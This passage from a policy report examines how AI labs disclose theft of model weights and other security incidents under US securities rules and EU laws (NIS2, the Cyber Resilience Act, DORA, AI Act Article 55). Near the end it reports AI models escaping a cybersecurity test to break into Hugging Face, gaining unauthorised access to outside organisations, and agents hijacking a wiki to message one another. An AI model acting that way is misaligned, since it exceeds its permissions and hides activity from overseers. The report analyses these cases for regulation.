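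On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

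The public learned far more about this theft from the trial than it could have from a Form 8-K, including how Ding avoided detection. But the trial took place only because prosecutors were able to arrest him. The indictment alleged that Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for early January 2024. If he had left before Google looked into his uploads, prosecutors might have kept the charges sealed in the hope that he would return, and no securities filing would have disclosed the theft.

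### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and rules on disclosure to investors played no part in how anyone found out. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files from one another's computers. Once many people had copies, Meta had no practical way to get the weights back.

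Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its decision to share the models with researchers. It sent legal notices asking websites to remove copies. Meta did not file a Form 8-K about the leak or tell investors that the leak was material, and Item 1.05 would not take effect for another nine months.

Even under today's rules, Meta might not have to report the leak of its model weights, because the leak may not have happened on Meta's information systems. If an approved researcher downloaded the weights with permission and later shared them from a home computer, the researcher broke the licence on somebody else's system. The answer would be different if the person had used a false identity to get access. The duty to report therefore depends heavily on how the first copy got out, even though the result for the public is the same.

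It would also be hard to show that the leak hurt shareholders. Meta was not selling LLaMA, and the leak may have helped the company. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the clear winner because programmers around the world were improving its model for free. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk that people would use the leaked model for fraud, malware and harassment. Those dangers would be material only if they led to lawsuits, new regulation or lost business for Meta. A far more capable model could raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

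### What the annual reports contain

Alphabet's cybersecurity disclosure under Item 106 takes up less than a page of its 2025 annual report and does not mention AI, model weights or Google DeepMind.

Alphabet lists "theft of our intellectual property" among its cybersecurity risks, along with attacks through suppliers, flaws in its products and attempts to compromise its infrastructure. It says that staff log security incidents across the company and its suppliers, and that a working group drawn from several departments regularly reviews the significant ones. Any that might be material go to designated senior managers, who take legal advice and make the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and internal auditors test the company's defences.

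If someone stole Gemini's weights, Alphabet's senior managers would decide whether to tell the public, not the researchers who best understood what the thief could do with the model. The researchers would presumably advise them, but Alphabet does not describe any role for Google DeepMind. Alphabet's security chief, a vice president with more than 20 years' experience, is responsible for the whole company.

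Alphabet also states that cybersecurity risks, including those from past incidents, have not materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition. It filed this statement a week after the jury convicted Ding, so readers can infer that management did not think his theft had a material effect. But the statement covers Alphabet as a whole, so it could be true even if a theft from Google DeepMind had cost several hundred million dollars.

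AI does appear in the risk factors section, where companies warn investors about what might go wrong. Alphabet warns that attackers increasingly use AI, sometimes to impersonate its executives, and that its own AI features may have unanticipated security weaknesses. It also mentions dishonest insiders and data theft by foreign states. None of these warnings is specific to its model weights or the security of its research.

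Alphabet warned that the confidentiality of its trade secrets "could be compromised", although a jury had just found that an employee, Ding, had stolen some. A reader of that warning alone would not have learned of the theft. The SEC had fined Unisys for presenting known intrusions as hypothetical risks, but Alphabet's position differed because Ding's case was already public and the company acknowledged elsewhere that it had suffered security incidents.

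Item 106 requires the same disclosures from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and none are specific to AI, so much of the difference between their answers is in how each company organises its cybersecurity work. Meta's board, for example, gave cybersecurity to its audit and risk oversight committee, while Amazon's set up a separate security committee. Investors can't tell from either arrangement whether the company would notice if an employee copied a model's weights.

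An outsider who finds no incident report from one of these companies cannot tell whether its AI division has had no thefts, thefts that the parent considered immaterial, or a theft that nobody has detected. Comparing annual reports can reveal a change of committee or a new kind of risk, but not how many incidents managers reviewed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, is a better source on the protection of model weights. It sets out stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. It describes how the company intends to prevent thefts, but does not list past thefts.

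## Privately held AI labs and undisclosed breaches, from 2023

The SEC's incident rules require Alphabet's managers to decide whether the theft of a model matters to investors, but they place no such duty on a private lab, however large it grows. Anthropic was still private in June 2026, when Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, what the company would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. If someone had copied its model weights that month, the rules would not have required it to file anything.

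### How a company that size stays private

A company becomes a registrant by listing its shares on an exchange, by selling them to the public in a registered offering, or by having too many shareholders. It can avoid the first two for as long as it likes. The shareholder limit is in section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added that section in 1964 because many companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges told their shareholders little.

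The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* explains the current test for registration. A company must register if it ends its financial year with more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of one class of its shares or 500 holders who are not accredited investors. An accredited investor is, roughly, an institution or a person with a high income or more than $1 million besides their home. The company then has 120 days to register. Any serious AI lab exceeds the asset threshold, so only the number of holders matters.

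Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which Lynn (2023) says pushed Google and Facebook towards going public, in *How Would the SEC Revisit the Definition of Securities Held of Record?* In early 2011 Goldman Sachs planned to pool its clients' money in a fund that would buy Facebook shares and count as a single holder. Facebook expected to pass 500 holders that year anyway, and it filed to go public in February 2012. Two months later Congress raised the limit in the JOBS Act, a law meant to help young companies raise money. The Act also excluded shares that employees receive as pay.

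A company that stays under the limit can still sell unlimited amounts of stock to accredited investors under Regulation D, a set of exemptions for private fundraising. It files only a short notice, which covers the size of the offering and the names of the people in charge but not the company's cybersecurity. Companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion this way in 2025, compared with $588 billion in 2009. A separate exemption, Rule 701, covers shares for employees. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 6.8 billion Class A shares outstanding before it went public, and its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, describes all of them as issued in private transactions.

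### Counting the holders

eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, from the government's online rulebook, counts the names on a company's own share register. A fund or a trust is one holder however many people have money in it, and so is a couple who own shares together. SEC staff have confirmed, in answers reproduced by PwC, that a company does not have to look behind the register for the people who ultimately own the shares.

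Suppose a private lab has the following shareholders, all with the same class of stock.

| Shareholders | People or firms | Counted today | Counted before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital funds and companies | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 40 pooled vehicles with 100 investors each | 4,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Current and former employees paid in shares | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Wealthy individuals who invested directly | 30 | 30 | 30 |
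| Total | 10,180 | 220 | 6,220 |

More than 10,000 people and firms have a stake in this lab, but the number counted under SEC rules is far below the limit that would require it to register. Under the old rules, the count would have been more than twelve times the limit, almost entirely because of the lab's employees. If the SEC counted each investor in the pooled vehicles today, the total would be 4,180 and the lab would have to register.

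The exclusion for employees does not extend to people who buy their shares. If 2,000 employees each sold to a different outsider, the lab would gain 2,000 holders. A company can prevent this by restricting resales and arranging for a few large funds to buy shares from employees who want cash. In August 2025 OpenAI warned the public that sales of its shares without its consent, including through pooled vehicles, would not be valid. OpenAI had other reasons to control who owned its stock, but such restrictions also limit the number of holders.

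An anti-evasion clause in the definition requires a company to count the beneficial owners if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone is using a form of ownership mainly to get around section 12(g). But a pooled vehicle usually has another purpose, such as admitting people who can't afford the lab's minimum investment, so it would be hard to show that its main purpose was to avoid registration.

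### What a private lab still owes

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as public ones. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors about its technology. Under the same rule, a lab selling shares to a fund cannot falsely claim that it has never had a serious breach.

A lab takes less legal risk by staying silent about a breach than by making a misleading statement to investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Large investors therefore ask about security before they buy and usually get written assurances in the purchase agreement. If an assurance proves false, they can sue for breach of contract, but they will normally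 have promised to keep what they learn confidential.

Customers' contracts tend to cover the customer's own data. A bank that uses a lab's model will want to know if someone has taken the bank's documents, but it may have no right to know about stolen training methods. Computing suppliers have more at stake. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract for computing power is worth $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. Companies that do this much business together have good reason to agree on how to report intrusions to each other, but those reports would not be public.

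The labs' largest backers are registrants. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. None of the three appears to have reported a security incident at a lab it partly owned. Item 1.05 covers systems that a registrant owns or uses, and owning shares in a lab doesn't make the lab's servers the investor's systems. A backer that hosts the lab's models or builds products on them is in a different position, because a breach could affect its own operations.

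A backer also has to consider the value of its investment. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its OpenAI stake at about $135 billion. A theft that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, but the loss might not appear in its accounts, since Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses instead of revaluing the stake at market prices. A backer also may not know about a theft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights. Any right those partners had to hear about breaches would have depended on their contracts.

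### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times first made the breach public on 4 July 2024, citing two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished the report as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

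OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and they informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, they saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of nothing linking him to a foreign state.

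Breach-notification laws also focus on customer data, but its absence from a theft is a poor measure of what the stolen material was worth. Engineers' discussions of unreleased technology can contain the kind of algorithmic insights that RAND later studied, and a rival could use them without any customer records. OpenAI's belief about the hacker's identity is harder to assess, and it may have been right. But a lone hacker can sell what he has copied, and the FBI, which sees evidence from many victims, was better placed than OpenAI to identify him.

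Some employees worried that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said his concerns had not led to his departure and the company disagreed with his description of its security.

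The two sides' dates are hard to reconcile. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast interview that a major security incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he was already working at OpenAI, and prompted him to send the memo to board members. The Times treated his remarks as a reference to the forum intrusion. Either someone has the order of events wrong or there was another incident that OpenAI has not described, and a dated public filing would have settled the question.

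The harm from this theft was probably limited. The Times reported little evidence that AI systems of the time posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest model would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. Her answer was about the models of mid-2024 and would be much harder to defend today.

### Why OpenAI did not have to tell anyone

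California's breach-notification law covers private companies too, but the Times did not report that the forum posts contained any of the personal information the law lists. The GDPR defines personal data more broadly, and an employee's name next to a message qualifies. However, it generally applies to a company without a European office only when the company is offering goods or services to people in Europe or monitoring them, and messages between colleagues in San Francisco fell outside those activities.

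The SEC did not adopt Item 1.05 until July 2023, and it would not have applied to OpenAI, which was not a registrant. In March 2022 Congress had passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, but that duty could not begin until CISA wrote detailed rules, which it had not yet proposed. Trade-secret law lets a victim sue the thief but does not require the victim to announce the theft. Neither California nor the European Union had yet passed a law on incidents at frontier developers.

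In April 2023, the month of the staff meeting, venture capital firms bought about $300 million of OpenAI's shares at a valuation of between $27 billion and $29 billion. It is not publicly known whether they asked about intrusions or what OpenAI told them. If they asked, a false answer could have been fraud.

The higher shareholder limit from 2012 probably made no difference here. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, so it might well have stayed private under the old limit too. A listing would not have guaranteed an announcement either. If OpenAI had been listed and the same theft had happened a year later, it would have had to decide whether the theft was material. The argument for disclosure would have been stronger than for Ding's thefts from Google, because OpenAI's value depended so heavily on its lead in research. But executives who thought the incident minor could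 still have concluded, as Alphabet apparently did, that no filing was necessary.

### What private labs chose to announce

Private AI companies have told customers or the public about other incidents. The examples below date from 2024 to the first half of 2026 and include Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models but is not a frontier developer.

| Company | What happened | When people heard |
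|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | A contractor sent an outsider a file of customer names and unpaid balances | It emailed the customers within days of finding out |
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Someone may have read passwords and keys stored with users' applications | It published a blog post in the week it detected the access |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Attacks disrupted its service and sign-ups | It posted a notice the same day |
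| OpenAI, November 2025 | An intruder copied customer data from its supplier Mixpanel | It published a notice the day after receiving the data |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | It accidentally released source code for its programming tool, Claude Code | It confirmed the mistake the same day, after an outsider had noticed it |

These announcements came much faster than most Form 8-K reports, but the companies had practical reasons to make them. Hugging Face's users needed to replace their keys, DeepSeek's users could see that the service wasn't working, and anybody could download Anthropic's code. None of the five announcements concerned stolen weights or research secrets. That may be because nobody stole any, or because such a theft gives a lab no similar reason to disclose it. The forum intrusion of 2023 exposed no customers and left no trace visible to outsiders, and OpenAI kept it private for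 more than a year.

Outsiders have also announced problems that the labs did not. Two days after DeepSeek's notice, the security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database, containing users' chat histories, that anyone on the internet could access. In July 2024, the same week as the Times article, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that the ChatGPT app for Mac computers was storing conversations without encryption. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then fixed the app.

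The Mixpanel notice shows how a lab writes when no regulator prescribes the contents. OpenAI (2025) stressed that "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and listed what the intruder had not taken, then gave dates and an account of what had happened. For a customer, this is more useful than many securities filings, which often don't describe the stolen data. Readers had to look elsewhere for some details. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), the attackers got in through a fraudulent text message, and Mixpanel detected them on 8 November, a day earlier than the date in OpenAI's notice.

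A voluntary notice is also easy to change. When the news broke, CyberInsider reported that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI's notice now includes a limited number who had submitted help requests or logged in to its developer site. OpenAI seems to have widened its account as it learned more, which a careful company should do. But a registrant that corrects a Form 8-K files an amendment, and the original stays in the SEC's database. A lab can edit its web page instead, and later readers may not realise that the first version was narrower.

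### The argument over large private companies

Legal scholars worried about very large private companies well before the AI boom. In 2021, George Georgiev traced how separate legal changes, including the JOBS Act, had broken down the division between public and private companies, under which a business that grew large enough eventually had to disclose information publicly. Elisabeth de Fontenay had argued in 2017 that private companies benefit from public companies' disclosures because investors use them to value private shares. If enough large companies stay private, less public information is available.

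Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson made an argument in 2013 that fits AI labs better. They thought that the heavy duties of public companies had never been only about investors, and that they also reflected society's wish to hold powerful institutions to account. On that view, having few shareholders of record is a poor reason to exempt a company with a billion users. But Congress wrote section 12(g) to protect investors, and even if a lab were registered, Item 1.05 would require it to disclose only the cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors.

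The usual defence of the exemptions is that sophisticated investors can look after themselves. The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), which held that a company may sell shares privately to people who are "able to fend for themselves" and have access to the kind of information that registration would provide. A large fund with such access may learn more about a lab's security than it would from any Form 8-K, without a public filing that attackers could also read.

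This answer works well for the fund but less well for the 6,000 employees in the earlier example, who took shares as part of their pay and had little chance to negotiate. Under Rule 701, a company that issues more than $10 million of shares to staff in a year must give them financial statements and a description of the risks, but it does not have to report each breach. People who invest through a pooled vehicle depend on its manager, who may have no right to information from the lab. Even large investors have less bargaining power when many others want the same shares.

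Bargaining also leaves out everyone who isn't an investor. A fund that learns of a theft usually wants it kept quiet, since publicity could reduce the value of the shares it holds. Investors also have less reason to press for public disclosure when they can bargain effectively for private information.

There is some evidence that mandatory disclosure benefits shareholders too. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen studied the 1964 law that created section 12(g). They estimated that shares of the companies it affected most outperformed those of comparable listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent between the law's proposal and the date it took effect. Investors evidently valued the information. The benefit to a frontier lab's investors would probably be smaller, because a lab raises most of its money from institutions that can demand answers, whereas those companies had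 many small shareholders who had previously received very little information.

The most developed proposal would have kept the limit of 2,000 but changed how companies count holders. In 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said that the number of record holders usually had "no meaningful relationship to the number of actual investors", and suggested that the SEC reconsider the definition of a record holder. Lynn expected the change to force large private companies to go public, as the old limit once had. The lab in the example would have been one of those companies.

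The SEC's power to do this alone was doubtful. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* points out that when Congress raised the limit in 2012, it declined to explicitly authorise the SEC to count the ultimate owners instead. The article also quotes a warning that the proposal meant "effectively reversing the JOBS Act without new legislation". But the SEC itself wrote the definition of a record holder in 1965 and has amended it several times. No court had to decide, because the SEC never formally proposed the change.

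Under Atkins, the SEC has tried to attract companies to the stock market by reducing the requirements they face once listed. WilmerHale (2026) lists proposals to give more public companies lighter reporting duties and make it easier for them to sell new shares. A lab that lists as a result would become subject to Item 1.05. Critics argue that companies stay private because private money is plentiful. The economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa provide some support for this view, having linked the fall in American public listings to a 1996 law that made private fundraising easier. Lighter reporting duties may do little to persuade a lab to list if it can raise tens of billions of dollars privately.

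## European reporting duties, from NIS2 to the AI Act

European reporting duties depend mainly on what a company does, so a private lab has much the same duties as a listed one. The GDPR covers personal data. Four other EU laws can require a company to report a security incident to the authorities: NIS2 for important services, the Cyber Resilience Act for software and devices, DORA for financial firms, and the AI Act for the most capable AI models. The authorities seldom publish the reports they receive under these four laws. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

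### NIS2 and AI as a cloud service

NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that the rest of the economy relies on, such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. An organisation is at least medium-sized if it has roughly 50 or more staff or more than €10 million in yearly turnover. AI development isn't one of the listed sectors, but the directive can cover a developer because of another service it sells.

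AI developers are most likely to fall under NIS2 as providers of cloud computing. The directive defines this as a digital service that gives customers on-demand access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and its preamble includes software supplied over the internet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon clearly run such services. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send requests to models on shared servers and pay for what they use. This fits the definition fairly well, though a lawyer could argue that the customer is buying answers rather than computing resources.

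The other categories fit AI developers less well. A data centre counts only if its owner offers it to others, so a cluster that a lab uses only for its own training does not count. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. The directive also covers organisations whose main goal is applied research for commercial use, which might describe a small lab but is unlikely to describe a company with more than a billion users.

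A company covered by NIS2 must report significant incidents to a national authority or to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a unit that helps organisations deal with attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or damage to other people or organisations. In Article 23 the European Union (2022) set three deadlines:

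- within 24 hours of becoming aware, an early warning that indicates whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries
- within 72 hours, a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, plus any technical traces of the attacker
- within a month of that notification, a final report

The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the duty as covering incidents with a significant impact on the company's services. An intruder can copy a weight file without interrupting any service. But under detailed rules the Commission adopted in October 2024 for cloud providers and some other digital businesses, an incident is significant if it has led, or could lead, to the theft of the company's trade secrets. Unpublished weights and training methods would normally be trade secrets. If OpenAI counts as a cloud provider, it would therefore have to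 report the theft of its main model, and might also have to report an intrusion like the 2023 one into its employee forum.

For the theft an engineer notices on 20 March, the early warning would be due on 21 March and the fuller notification on 23 March, about four weeks before the Form 8-K.

Because NIS2 is a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. Many were late, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them, including Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their main European offices.

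### The Cyber Resilience Act and installed software

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products on the EU market. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while the full technical requirements apply from December 2027. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that before these duties began, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities by sharing intelligence voluntarily.

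A manufacturer must now report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists deadlines like those in NIS2, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report on an incident is due within a month, and the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company files once, on an ENISA-run platform that opened the day the duties began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). The CSIRT in the company's home country passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, unless it has security reasons to wait.

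An AI developer is a manufacturer under this law if it supplies software that customers install, such as a phone app or a coding tool like Claude Code. The servers behind an app count as part of the product if the developer is responsible for their software and the app needs them to perform one of its functions. A chatbot that people can reach only through a website is a service and falls under NIS2. Downloadable weights are harder to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads, though companies usually release weights and code together.

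The duty is narrower than it sounds. In 2024 the ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations without encryption. Under today's rules, OpenAI would have had to report that vulnerability only if somebody was exploiting it. The theft of weights from a training cluster would probably not count either, because it would not make users' apps less secure. If an intruder slipped malicious code into an update, the developer would clearly have to report it and inform the affected users, and a warning to millions of users would soon reach the press.

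### DORA and financial customers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report major computer incidents to their regulators on standard templates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. If a bank's payment checks run on a private lab's model and an attack on the lab shuts the checks down, the bank may have to file a report, and it will need details from the lab to do so. DORA requires financial firms to write this kind of help into their supply contracts.

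Under DORA, regulators can also supervise a technology supplier directly if enough of the financial system depends on it. Their first list of such suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI lab. DORA is a poor way to learn about stolen model weights, because a bank's service would continue as normal after the theft.

### Article 55 of the AI Act

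The AI Act's preamble lists model theft among the dangers that developers should protect against. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which roughly means the most capable models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

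The European Union (2024) requires these providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

The Act does not specify how many days that phrase allows. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets a deadline for each kind of incident.

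| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start it. For the theft noticed on 20 March, the report would be due on 25 March. Developers get less time to report a breach than a death, perhaps because officials can still limit the damage from a breach.

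An initial report must cover the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response, and any actions the developer recommends to officials. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a developer might treat a theft of model weights as resolved while the thief still has them.

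This is far more than the SEC asks for in a Form 8-K. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for the reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, suggests that the template should have included a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

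### Whether stolen weights are a serious incident

The Code's glossary defines the exfiltration of model weights as "access or transfer" of a model's weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A hacker who only opened the file would meet that definition, even if no one was harmed.

However, the Act's own definitions take priority over the Code's. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and a cybersecurity breach is not among the results it lists. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious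 harm to property or the environment.

A developer that wanted to stay silent could therefore argue that a theft becomes reportable only when somebody uses the stolen copy to cause one of those harms, and that a break-in at a file server is not an incident of an AI system. The AI Office could reply that losing control of a file worth billions is serious harm to property, and that the word "indirectly" can include later harm. The Code's signatories also agreed to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

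The AI Office would have the stronger argument against a company that signed the Code. The Code names the theft of weights and sets a deadline for reporting it, which would be pointless if a theft never counted as a serious incident without physical harm. The answer is unclear for a company that did not sign. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

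Research secrets are less well protected. A model's "associated assets" might include its training code, but probably not a general training method that a lab has not yet used in any model. For such methods, NIS2's rule on trade secrets may matter more than the AI Act.

### Models still in development

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters applies this exemption to a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. He concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. By the same reasoning, a developer might not have to report the theft of a model a week before its launch, even though the weights of an unreleased model may be the most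 valuable it has.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view of the July attack in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although they accept that future incidents may not be reportable. Whether the July attack was reportable could depend on which models took part. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI called an unreleased research model "chiefly" responsible, so a released model may also have played some part.

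The Code goes further than Küsters' reading of the Act, as its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the AI Office might struggle to fine a signatory for not reporting an incident with an unreleased model. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the question of pre-release incidents through the Code, formal guidance or a dedicated mechanism. He points out that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified operations, and that the most demanding tests of an AI model also take place before release.

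### Who signed the Code

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission lists 21 signatories and adds that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists three Chinese developers that did not sign.

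| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

A developer that did not sign must still comply with Article 55 if it offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, but it has to show its compliance in some other way. It must report a theft without undue delay, but the five-day limit does not apply to it. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines in return for their commitments. Meta, whose model weights spread across the internet in 2023, is the only large American developer that refused to sign.

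The number of companies covered could grow. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have such duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

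### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main rules or for supplying incomplete information. For OpenAI, which expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, the maximum would be about $1 billion. By comparison, Unisys paid the SEC $4 million for misleading investors about its intrusions.

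The AI Office has few people to look for violations. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone.

Even so, the AI Office acted quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the Commission had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained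 unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. In September it emerged that the company had also filed an incident report about a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web calls this the first serious incident report of the new enforcement period. OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

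Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed the report but would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they said anything publicly. It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the incident doesn't fit easily into any of the Code's categories.

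By contrast, OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

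In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, OpenAI's own models were the intruders. Both cases are useful tests of the reporting duty, but they don't show how a developer would behave if it had to report the theft of its own model weights.

### The omnibus laws and the planned single portal

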